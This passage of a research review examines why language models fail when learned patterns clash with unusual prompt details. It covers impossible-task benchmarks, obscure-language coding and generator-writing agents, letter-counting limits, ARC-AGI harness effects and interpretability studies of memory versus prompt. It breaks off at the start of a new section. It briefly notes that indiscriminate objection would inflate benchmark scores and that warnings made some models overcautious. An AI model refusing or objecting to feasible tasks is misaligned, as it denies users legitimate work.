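In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including some newer than those in CORE-100, on a benchmark called SaliTrap. Its 1,145 questions present impossible tasks, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, as ordinary planning problems, with numbers that make a calculation seem called for. A model passes only if it identifies the problem and doesn't go along with the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 55%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%, and 8 of the 12 models scored below 30%. On average, the models did worse on questions that contained more numbers.

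These scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote questions and kept those that a strong model got wrong. SaliTrap also has no matching set of feasible tasks, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. This also weakens the finding that a short instruction to check feasibility greatly improved scores, since Li and colleagues' reasoning implies that some of the improvement could come from a general tendency to object.

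Wu, Xue and colleagues argue that models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but gone along with the task anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding story. Each model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. This supports the view that framing can override knowledge, but the test covered only cases where the model had shown that it noticed the problem, so it doesn't show what the models knew when they went ahead without objecting.

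The original question also continued to cause errors. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tried a version of it in consumer chat apps in May and got 21 wrong answers in 51 runs. The apps' GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 all failed with thinking off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. Claude Opus 4.7 passed, but Kimi K2.6 failed with and without thinking. Most configurations had only one run, and according to the project's website, *The Carwash Test*, only the first response counts, so a single result is weak evidence of a model's reliability. With thinking off, the four GPT models also gave the same wrong answer word for word, so those four failures are probably not independent.

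A page that Opper had published by June 2026 shows Claude Opus 4.8 answering "drive" and GPT-5.5 answering "walk". Danilevsky told IBM that the question no longer works as a test, because it has spread online and models have learned it. GPT-5.5's answer suggests that not every model had learned it. But a correct answer from a newer model is now weak evidence, since the model may have seen the solution. The edited pairs in CORE-100 partly avoid this problem, but there seem to be no CORE-100 results yet for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or their successors.

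## Tasks with little precedent and long repetitive procedures

Models get the car wash question wrong because one answer is too familiar. With a rare programming language, no strong habit leads the model to a wrong answer, but its training data contains little that it can imitate. Every model can state the rule for counting several hundred identical letters, but its training text presumably contains few examples of anyone applying the rule that many times in a row.

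### Easy problems in obscure languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 short programming problems to solve in five languages invented as jokes or challenges. The problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Each prompt included documentation for the language, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. The table shows how many GitHub projects carry each language's tag (Python has about 685,000) and the best score any of five models reached with any method.

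| Language | What a program looks like | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid, which the program crosses in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
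| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79 in each. The models could therefore solve the problems but could not express the solutions in the obscure languages, where they succeeded only on problems from the 20 easiest.

A Brainfuck fragment shows why even an easy problem causes trouble. The task was to read two whole numbers and print their sum, and one model's first attempt was

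`,>,[<+>-]<.`

A comma reads one character of input into the current memory cell as a numeric code, and a full stop prints the cell's contents as a character. The arrows move to the next or previous cell, and "+" and "-" change the current cell by 1. The commands in square brackets repeat until the current cell reaches zero. This program reads two characters into neighbouring cells, then moves the second cell's value into the first, one unit at a time, leaving the sum in the first cell.

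This program correctly adds two cells. But given the input "5 7", it reads the character 5 (code 53) and the space after it (code 32), adds the codes to get 85, and prints the letter U. A correct program has to skip the space, convert digits into numbers, handle minus signs and longer numbers, and print the answer digit by digit. Python does most of this with built-in functions.

Most of GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs at least ran. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before running. In Whitespace, for example, models kept adding visible text even when the prompt forbade it.

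Sharma and Chopra report that adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. It is unclear what those examples contained. The paper says they revealed no solutions to the test problems, but its appendix lists three of the benchmark's own easy problems as the examples. If the prompts did include those solutions, a model could have solved 3 of the 80 problems by copying them, yet GPT-5.4 solved only 2 in Brainfuck.

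Examples can help when an unfamiliar language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

Letting models see their test results and revise their programs up to five times helped a little and produced the study's best score, GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge-98.

### Are these languages hard for anyone?

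Sharma and Chopra treat the gap with Python mainly as an effect of unfamiliarity, because all five languages can in principle express any program. But a language that can express any program can still be very hard to write in. Brainfuck has no named variables or functions, and its inventor wanted the smallest possible compiler, not a usable language. Even someone who knew Brainfuck well would write Python much faster and with fewer mistakes.

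The paper gives two replies to this objection. First, one of its authors wrote working solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, the program that runs the code. Second, frontier models solve olympiad problems and open questions in mathematics, so difficulty alone should not bring their scores close to zero.

Neither reply settles the matter. The author could run a draft, find the mistake and try again without a limit of five revisions, and the study tested no one else. Success at olympiad mathematics shows that models can come up with difficult ideas, but programming in Brainfuck mostly requires long, exact bookkeeping.

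The scores also don't closely track how rare a language is. Models did best in Befunge-98, which has far fewer GitHub projects than Brainfuck and fewer than Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment, such as one that varies how often a model sees an invented language of matched complexity in training. The tests that rewrote an ordinary language in Caucasian Albanian letters come closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliarity, because they kept the programs' structure.

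### Agents that generate the unfamiliar code

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. An agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and could reuse files from earlier problems. It could run its code any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem to hidden tests. The study left out Unlambda only because its interpreter was too slow.

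| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 88% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 21% | 14% | 6% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 8% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 3% | 6% | 5% | 11.3% |

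In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. The prompt did not suggest this. On the problem of adding two numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed.

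The generator helps because Python can keep track of details that the Brainfuck code leaves implicit, such as which memory cell holds which digit. The model also only has to work out the commands for an operation like "add these two cells" once, because a Python function can then produce them correctly every time.

To test whether using Python programs to generate the code caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write the code directly. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Changing the generator's language had much less effect. Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems with JavaScript generators and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

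GPT-5.4 took part in both studies, so the change in its results wasn't due to a newer model. Its best Brainfuck score in the first study was 5 problems out of 80. In the second, it solved 29 when it could run its code freely but had to write it by hand, and 79 when it could also use a generator. The studies differ in other ways, such as the files that agents could carry over between problems, so these scores only roughly separate the effect of running code from the effect of using a generator. Still, the first study's view that the lack of improvement from examples showed a real capability ceiling no longer holds. That study measured how well models write unfamiliar code with little or no chance to test it.

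Whitespace is the clearest case. No model solved any Whitespace problems in the first study, but three agents solved all 80 in the second. Ordinary text editing tends to corrupt a Whitespace program, so agents need a script to produce one. At least part of the difficulty was typing invisible characters by hand rather than understanding the language.

Some models did poorly even with tools. Kimi K2.5 scored 77% on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real Python projects, close to GPT-5.4's 78%, but the two were 88 points apart on the obscure languages. Sharma and colleagues tried to teach the strong agents' method to three weaker ones. Written advice to build a generator made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 8. When the weaker agents also received a small library of working generator code, with no solutions in it,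 Sonnet reached 64 and GPT-5.4 mini 53, so both could evidently use generator code that they could not build themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7.

The strong agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This is sensible, and most users would care only that the final program works, but it makes the agents' scores weak evidence of how well a model can apply unfamiliar rules unaided. The 27 and 29 problems that the agents solved by hand are better evidence, and those counts are still far above the first study's results.

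### Counting the letter a

Dai and Fan of Stanford University tested how long a language model can repeat a rule without tools such as a Python generator, which repeats a rule thousands of times without error. The prompt asks how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a, a", and the model has to reply with a single number.

The first version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026) tested 126 model variants, giving each 16 sequences of random length within 20% of a starting length of 32. If the average error was under 5% of that length, the test moved on to longer sequences. Otherwise, it searched for the longest length at which the model still passed.

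The current version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), covers 205 models and uses a stricter procedure. It tests every length in turn, starting from 1, and accepts only exact answers. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right.

The median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, GPT-5.4 208 and GPT-5.6 Sol 96. Repeated measurements of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little. The median model's capacity was 0.045% of its advertised context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. From the oldest group of models to the newest, the median capacity grew 1.6-fold, while context windows grew about 80-fold.

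Accuracy typically fell abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% as the count increased by about a tenth of the model's capacity. A model that could count to 200 would therefore go from mostly right to mostly wrong within about 20 letters. All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate such a drop, as it did with ciphers, but some of the errors here were large. In the first version, many models gave round numbers such as 500 or 1,000 when the true count was far away.

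Later data from Dai and Fan suggest that some models keep part of the count, although they first described this as a collapse into guessing. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 56 answers after it passed its limit. Nine were right, and 32 of the 47 wrong ones were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was right in 49 of the 56. The model made the same kind of error when it had to write the number in words, so it did not lose the hundred while writing the final answer.

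Counting capacity also depends on details that should not matter. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). But the ranking of the 16 models stayed mostly the same across 11 such variants, and differences between models accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in capacity.

### Why reasoning helps so little

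Dai and Fan compared the counting capacity of 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens and should help in the way that making marks helps people count long lists. Most models had enough tokens to reason. Sixteen ran out, and giving those four times as many raised their capacity by a median of only about 12 letters.

They attribute this to the letters being identical. If a model notes "50 so far", nothing in the sequence shows which letter was the fiftieth, so it can't find its place again. It could try copying out the sequence with a number beside each letter, but two models asked only to reproduce the sequence made mistakes after a few hundred letters.

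If this explanation is right, reasoning should help when a model can write down the current state of the task. Another test required models to follow four objects through a series of swaps. Reasoning raised the number of swaps the median model could follow 4.6-fold, but raised its counting capacity by only 7%. The effect varied widely between models. Among a set of open models examined more closely, reasoning more than doubled one model's capacity and cut another's by 40%.

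### Inside Gemma 3

Dai and Fan also looked for the count inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model made its first mistake at 27 letters, then kept giving the same few answers, such as 60 and later 100.

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In several of Gemma's 62 layers, one combination of the activations at the end of the prompt increased linearly with the number of letters. This pattern broke down at the same point as the model's answers. Beyond that point, the model often no longer gave the correct number a higher probability than the alternatives, even when the researchers fixed the format of the answer.

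A pattern that tracks the count might not affect the answer. To check, the researchers took a prompt with 10 letters and replaced some of its activations with those from prompts with 1 to 26 letters. If the activations carry the count, the answer should change even though the text still has 10 letters. Replacing the activations at the letters had a strong effect around layer 31, in the middle of the network. Replacing them only at the end of the prompt had an effect in late layers, in the low 50s. The model therefore seems to build up a count across the letters and later move it to the position where it begins its answer.

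They then tried to repair failed counts on sequences beyond the model's limit by shifting the activations at the end of the prompt to where the straight-line pattern would put the correct number. This did not reliably restore the right answer, so the count must depend on more than that pattern.

The first version compares the mechanism to counting on fingers, with a fixed number of internal states that run out. There is good evidence that the internal count is limited, but the limit drops when section signs replace commas, which should not happen if the number of states is fixed.

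In six other open models, Dai and Fan found that a signal in the early layers kept rising with the true count beyond the limit, though more weakly, while the signal in the last layer fell. The claim that the count is lost therefore also needed revision, because some information about the count survived in these models but did not reach the answer.

### Does a counting limit mean that models can't follow rules?

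The counting test measures how long a model can carry out a rule without running code, not whether it can identify the rule or use code to apply it. A model that can run code can count the letters at any length with `text.count("a")`, and writing that line requires interpreting the question and choosing the right procedure. The agents that built Brainfuck generators did the same with much harder procedures. The first version's conclusion that "all models lack open-ended logical generalization" and can't reliably carry out even simple learned rules is therefore broader than these results support.

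A program can count letters directly if they are in a file. If they are only in the prompt, the model has to copy them into the program, and copying breaks down after a few hundred letters. A model whose code tool cannot access the original text would therefore still get long counts wrong.

A model that hands the work to Python is arguably not following the rules itself, just as using a calculator doesn't prove skill in arithmetic. In that narrower sense, the test does reveal a limit, but the limit depends on the task. Three models followed chains of pointers, in which each step names the next, at lengths up to several times their counting limits. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) tested how well seven models keep to a list of rules during a long answer. All seven got worse as the answer went on, but at widely different rates. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning dropped to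 50% after 197 words. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini was about 170,000 words, presumably an extrapolation, even though the model could count only 41 letters in Dai and Fan's test.

Dai and Fan have since narrowed their claim. They now hypothesise that counting measures the ability to keep track of a total that changes at every step and is never written down in the text, and that long projects may depend on this ability. The best evidence is a correlation between models' counting capacity and their time horizons, as published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The correlation was 0.74 after controlling for general capability, but it covers only 24 models and was found by searching 66 benchmarks. It holds after a correction for that search, but it is still unclear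 whether knowing a model's counting capacity would improve predictions of its time horizon.

### ARC-AGI in late 2026

The ARC-AGI tests use rules that the solver has not seen before. In the first two versions, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test in that year's competition, and that the winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

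ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover by acting. The best competition entry scored 72.56%. Results for commercial models depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and 99.9% with OpenAI's own (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, also with a special harness.

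Memory probably explains part of the difference. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its low score when it could keep its previous reasoning and condense older material instead of losing it. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new settings.

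Near-perfect scores show that a leading model with good memory support can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. But the format has become more familiar since the first versions appeared. Dai and Fan found that models trained after the release of ARC-AGI-2 did much better on it than earlier models with similar counting capacities, possibly in part because the newer models had practiced such puzzles.

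## How stored knowledge and the prompt compete inside a model

Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned the boat's new 300 kg limit but still gave a plan with five crossings. Researchers study how a learned pattern can override new information in the prompt by examining a model's internal calculations while it completes a prompt that contradicts a fact it has learned. Much of the detailed work used GPT-2, from 2019, and the Pythia models, from 2023, which are far weaker than current systems but small enough to analyze closely.

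### How the parts add up to an answer

The activations for each token build up in a running list known as the residual stream. Each layer adds to the list twice:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Several attention heads produce the attention output by bringing in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block processes each token's list of numbers separately. According to research summarised in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), models store facts mainly in the feed-forward blocks, and attention then retrieves them. To copy from the prompt, some heads instead find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came next, which researchers call induction.

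After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token. A token that scores 1 point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable. Because the list is a sum that includes each head's contribution, researchers can convert that contribution into scores in the same way to see which answer it makes more likely, although this is less reliable in early layers.

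### Apple or Google

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The stored answer is "Apple" and the prompt's answer is "Google". The smallest version of GPT-2 ranked the prompt's answer above the stored one for 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

The first five of the model's 12 layers had almost no effect on which answer won. In the later layers, attention heads contributed more than feed-forward blocks to the lead of "Google", and a few heads accounted for most of the attention heads' contribution.

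Two heads near the end of the network attended to the word "Google" in the prompt, as the copying heads did, but lowered its score. This favoured "Apple" without raising its score. If the rest of the network gave "Google" 15 points and "Apple" 14, and the two heads each took 1 point off "Google", "Apple" would win by 14 to 13. These totals are invented, but each head actually lowered the score of the prompt's answer by about 1.1. The stored answer can therefore win because the copied answer's score falls, even if the model doesn't recall the fact more strongly.

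Turning off both heads cut the stored answer's share from 4% to under 1%. When Ortu and colleagues instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the share rose to 50%.

GPT-2's 96% probably came from completing a repeated sentence rather than from following a rule. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study with different wording. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" should have made the stored answer more common, but its share fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, raised the stored answer's share to about 50%.

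The replication confirmed most of the original findings about GPT-2 and Pythia but exposed problems with the prompts. GPT-2 did not give the true answer on its own for almost half of them, so many contained no real conflict. Removing these barely changed the outcome, but the choice of topics had a larger effect. Over half the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many named a product that begins with its maker's name, such as "Honda Aviator". Strengthening the two heads made the model favor the stored answer for vehicles, electronics and telecoms, but it still gave the copied answer most of the time in all other categories.

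### One head and the capital of Poland

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had earlier tried to make a model favor the prompt over its stored knowledge. They gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked it for the capital. They paired 248 countries with one another's capitals, which gave 62,992 prompts.

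In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, researchers measured which of the two cities each of the 384 attention heads favoured. One head in layer 15 consistently favoured the stored answer. They multiplied its output by −0.7 so that it worked against that answer. The table compares this with the other interventions.

| Model | Change | Answer measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Reverse one memory head | Prompt's | 26% | 86% |
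| Pythia 1.4B | Strengthen the same head | Stored | 43% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small | Strengthen two suppressing heads | Stored | 4% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Strengthen three such heads | Stored | 30% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Turn off one copying head, or strengthen two opposing heads | Stored | 15% | 22% |

Reversing a single attention head had a large effect, but only on capitals. The head promoted geographical words in general. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on a set of facts from many fields, both the stored answers and the prompt's answers became less common, and the model more often gave an answer that was neither. The head is therefore unlikely to be a general switch between memory and the prompt.

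The small effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model in the table, suggests the same thing. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that this model may spread the work over more heads, or that their method missed the important ones. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same part of a model can contribute to both memory and use of the prompt, and proposed a steering method that accounts for this. Earlier, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reported that removing selected heads increased the use of stored knowledge by 44.0% or the use of the prompt by 38.5%. Such methods can change how much a model relies on each source, but they do not determine which source is right. A model that always favoured the prompt would handle redefined symbols better but also repeat more false claims in the prompt.

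### How wording changes the winner

Yu and colleagues gave Pythia prompts that named the wrong city as a country's capital. The model gave the capital it had learned in training more often when the country was common in its training data, and it copied the prompt's city less often when that city was common. Larger models gave the learned capital more often. The result for cities differs from the Bayesian account of ciphers, in which common words are easier to produce. This may be because a model that has often seen "London" has also learned which country it belongs to.

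In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated these tests on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and added facts about athletes, books, companies and languages. Larger models again tended to give the stored answer more often, partly because small models have fewer facts to recall. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any test book's author, even without a false claim in the prompt.

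How often a country appears in text clearly affected 17 of the 31 models but had no effect on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These two models may have been trained on so much text that they store even rare facts firmly. Alternatively, the frequencies, which were measured in general text, may not match those in Qwen's training data.

Wording had a much larger effect than size or frequency. After a false claim about a capital, Qwen3-14B never favoured the stored answer when the prompt asked a plain question, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. "Of course" usually introduces something well known, so the phrase itself may have cued the familiar answer.

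Even irrelevant text can change which answer a model gives. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a passage about plant cells between the false claim and the question, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the prompt's answer 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same passage lowered a small Ministral model's rate by 39 percentage points. Stating the false claim twice had a more consistent effect, at least in the Pythia models, all of which then gave the prompt's answer 85% to 97% of the time.

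These results show that a single score can't measure how strongly a model relies on stored facts, much as QwQ 32B's score on swapped operators depended on the notation. But all the models had to answer directly, without a chat format, in at most ten tokens, so the tests do not show what reasoning models do when they can work through the conflict first.

Models usually follow the prompt over stored knowledge when the source is plausible and the prompt contains no reminder of the stored answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models did so 94% to 100% of the time. Models are more likely to fail when the prompt conflicts with a strong association. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey in China. When asked who lives in Russia, Mistral 7B answered that neither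 did, because Li Wei is a Chinese name.

### How training data affect the balance

A model can answer from what training has stored in its weights, or it can learn from examples in the prompt without changing those weights. To find out what favours each, Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained small networks on images of handwritten characters (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, but they were not language models themselves.

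Each training sequence had eight characters with their labels, followed by one more character to label. A character's label stayed the same throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In many sequences, the final character had appeared earlier, so the network could copy its label instead. One test used new characters with randomly assigned labels to check whether the network could learn from the sequence. To measure what it had memorised, another test used familiar characters that had not appeared earlier in the sequence.

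Models learned better from the sequence when characters appeared in clusters, when there were many different characters, and when the same character had different labels in different sequences. Ordinary language has all these features. A name may appear ten times in one article and then not for thousands of pages, and many words have several meanings.

At first, improving the network's ability to memorise characters' labels weakened its ability to learn new labels from the sequence, and vice versa. The two abilities coexisted when a few characters were very common and most were rare, as words are in ordinary text. In the best case, frequency was proportional to 1 ÷ rank, so the tenth most common character appeared a tenth as often as the most common one. The network then memorised the labels of common characters, but never those of rare ones, and could still learn new labels from the sequence.

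If language models work similarly, they should tend to use the stored meaning of a common symbol and take the meaning of a rare one from the prompt. This matches the results on programs, where most models did worse when "+" meant subtraction than when an unfamiliar letter meant addition. But Chan and colleagues' experiments don't measure direct competition between a stored label and a new one, because they counted only the two labels in the test sequence as possible answers, which excluded a character's old label.

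The ability to learn from the prompt may also fade with longer training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as the earlier study did. The networks first learned to use the sequence, then gradually went back to memorised labels. Training error, the usual measure of progress, kept falling and so did not reveal the change.

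Wider networks lost the ability more slowly, which suggests that the two kinds of learning compete for capacity in the residual stream. A penalty on large weights prevented the loss for as long as the tests ran, but networks trained with it memorised almost nothing. Singh and colleagues note that nobody had documented such a loss in large language models, perhaps because the uneven frequency of words delays it. The result is a reason to check current models for the problem, but it doesn't show that they have it.

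### Examples with the labels flipped

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested a similar conflict in real language models with the flipped-label experiments in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. Each prompt gave the model 16 examples per label for a task such as deciding whether a review is positive, but with the labels reversed. They graded the answers by the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score close to 0%.

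The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so the model mostly followed the examples. Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the GPT-3 models dropped only to about the level of guessing. Larger models were better at overriding their priors, even though those priors were presumably stronger.

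This seems to conflict with the results on capitals, where larger models were more likely to keep the stored answer. The amount of evidence may explain the difference. A single false sentence could be a mistake, but 32 consistent examples show the new rule clearly. Larger models may keep a well-learned answer after one contradiction but also be better at recognising a repeated pattern.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which removes the prior instead of contradicting it. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. Training PaLM to follow instructions improved its results with these words but made it worse at following reversed labels. None of the instruction-trained versions scored below chance, even when every label was reversed.

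That side effect does not seem to be general. Fouilhé and colleagues found that training after the initial text-prediction stage made the Qwen3 models rely less on stored facts, by 13 points on average, whereas the instruction-trained Ministral 3 models relied on them more, by 21 points.

Learning the reversed labels also doesn't remove the prior completely. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMa and Falcon models and found that, even with as many examples as the tests allowed, they usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones. All these models are old, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current systems.

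### How models do arithmetic

Stored patterns also affect calculations, even when a model has not memorised the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models, including two versions of Llama 3, answering problems such as "226 − 68 =" directly. The researchers swapped in activations from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", to see which parts of a model affected the answer, as Dai and Fan did with counting.

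In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads brought the numbers and the operator to the final position, where feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network produced the answer. The parts that Nikankin and colleagues identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. Within those later blocks, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or roughly 1.5% of them. (A neuron here is a single number that the block computes.)

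Many of these neurons act as simple rules. One responds to subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to different features, such as the range of one of the two numbers. Each rule adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and could match 91% of the most important neurons to such a rule. The model had therefore learned something more general than a list of sums, but not the column method that children learn in school.

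The study used problems that the models got right, with numbers small enough to be single tokens, so its account explains immediate answers to easy sums better than long written calculations.

Anthropic reported similar results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the model's internal steps on a range of tasks. A review of the paper describes parts that work like entries in an addition table. One responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Anthropic notes that the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

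Rules like these would cause predictable errors when the base changes. In 27 + 35, an entry for 7 and 5 would favour an answer ending in 2, and a rule for the approximate size of the result would favour one in the sixties. The most likely mistake in base 9 is therefore 62 instead of 63. A model can avoid this mistake by writing out steps that use ordinary sums, such as 7 + 5 = 12 and 12 − 9 = 3.

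Redefined operators should cause a related problem. In Llama 3 8B, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation. If "+" means subtraction, the model has to use the neurons for subtraction in response to a symbol that normally activates those for addition. This is an inference, because Nikankin and colleagues based their account on normal arithmetic rather than problems with changed rules.

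### Features that separate recall from reasoning

Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a signal that a model is reciting from memory. They compared a model's activations on inputs that call for reasoning with those on inputs that call for recall, and found that the two groups differ along a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. They argue that this direction helps control whether a model reasons or recalls, and that shifting the activations along it can change the model's behaviour.

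Later work partly supports this. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of input. It also describes DiRL, a 2026 training method that uses such a direction to guide a model's exploration during reinforcement learning. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) examines the related question of whether recall and reasoning depend on different heads and layers.

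However, separating two kinds of question is easier than detecting an error. A question about a capital city differs from a mathematics problem in subject, vocabulary and length, and a direction that separates them could be tracking any of these differences. It is still unclear whether such a direction can predict which altered puzzles a model will get wrong.

The two locker puzzles would make a better test because they share almost all their wording and both call for reasoning. A useful signal would show, before the model answers, whether it is reciting 10 or working out 50. To show that the signal can also correct errors, researchers would need to shift the activations and check that accuracy improves on the altered puzzle without falling on the original.

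## How far reasoning training, prompts and tools close the gap

Nobody can yet reliably correct a recited answer by adjusting a model's activations, so the practical remedies change the prompt, the training or the tools. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, distinguishes three ways a reasoning model can fail. Its chain of thought may miss an instruction, resolve a conflict wrongly, or reach the right decision but be followed by a final answer that doesn't carry it out. The main remedies act at different points in this sequence.

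| Remedy | How it acts | Where it should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or hint | Draws attention to the unusual detail | Changed conditions that look like mistakes |
| Chain of thought and reasoning training | Leave room to apply a rule and check the result | Changed rules that take several steps to apply |
| Training on altered examples | Weakens the link between a cue and its usual answer | Renamed symbols and redefined rules |
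| Running code | Carries out the steps exactly | Long or repetitive procedures |

### Warnings

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the answers to competition mathematics problems by adding conditions. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, solved 73% of the original problems from the AIME competition but only 30% of the altered ones. The researchers then added a hint that the problem contained no typos and had to be followed as written.

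The best of three wordings of the hint raised accuracy on the altered problems to 43% without lowering accuracy on the originals. On a second set, drawn from MATH-500, the same wording raised accuracy on altered problems from 31% to 41%. The least effective wording added only 6 points on the first set and 1 on the second. Even the best wording recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy on either set. Yan and colleagues' instruction to read altered problems literally had recovered about a fifth of o1's lost accuracy.

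A warning is most useful to someone who already knows which detail is unusual. General warnings can also make a model too cautious, as they did on some of the car wash questions.

### How reasoning training helps

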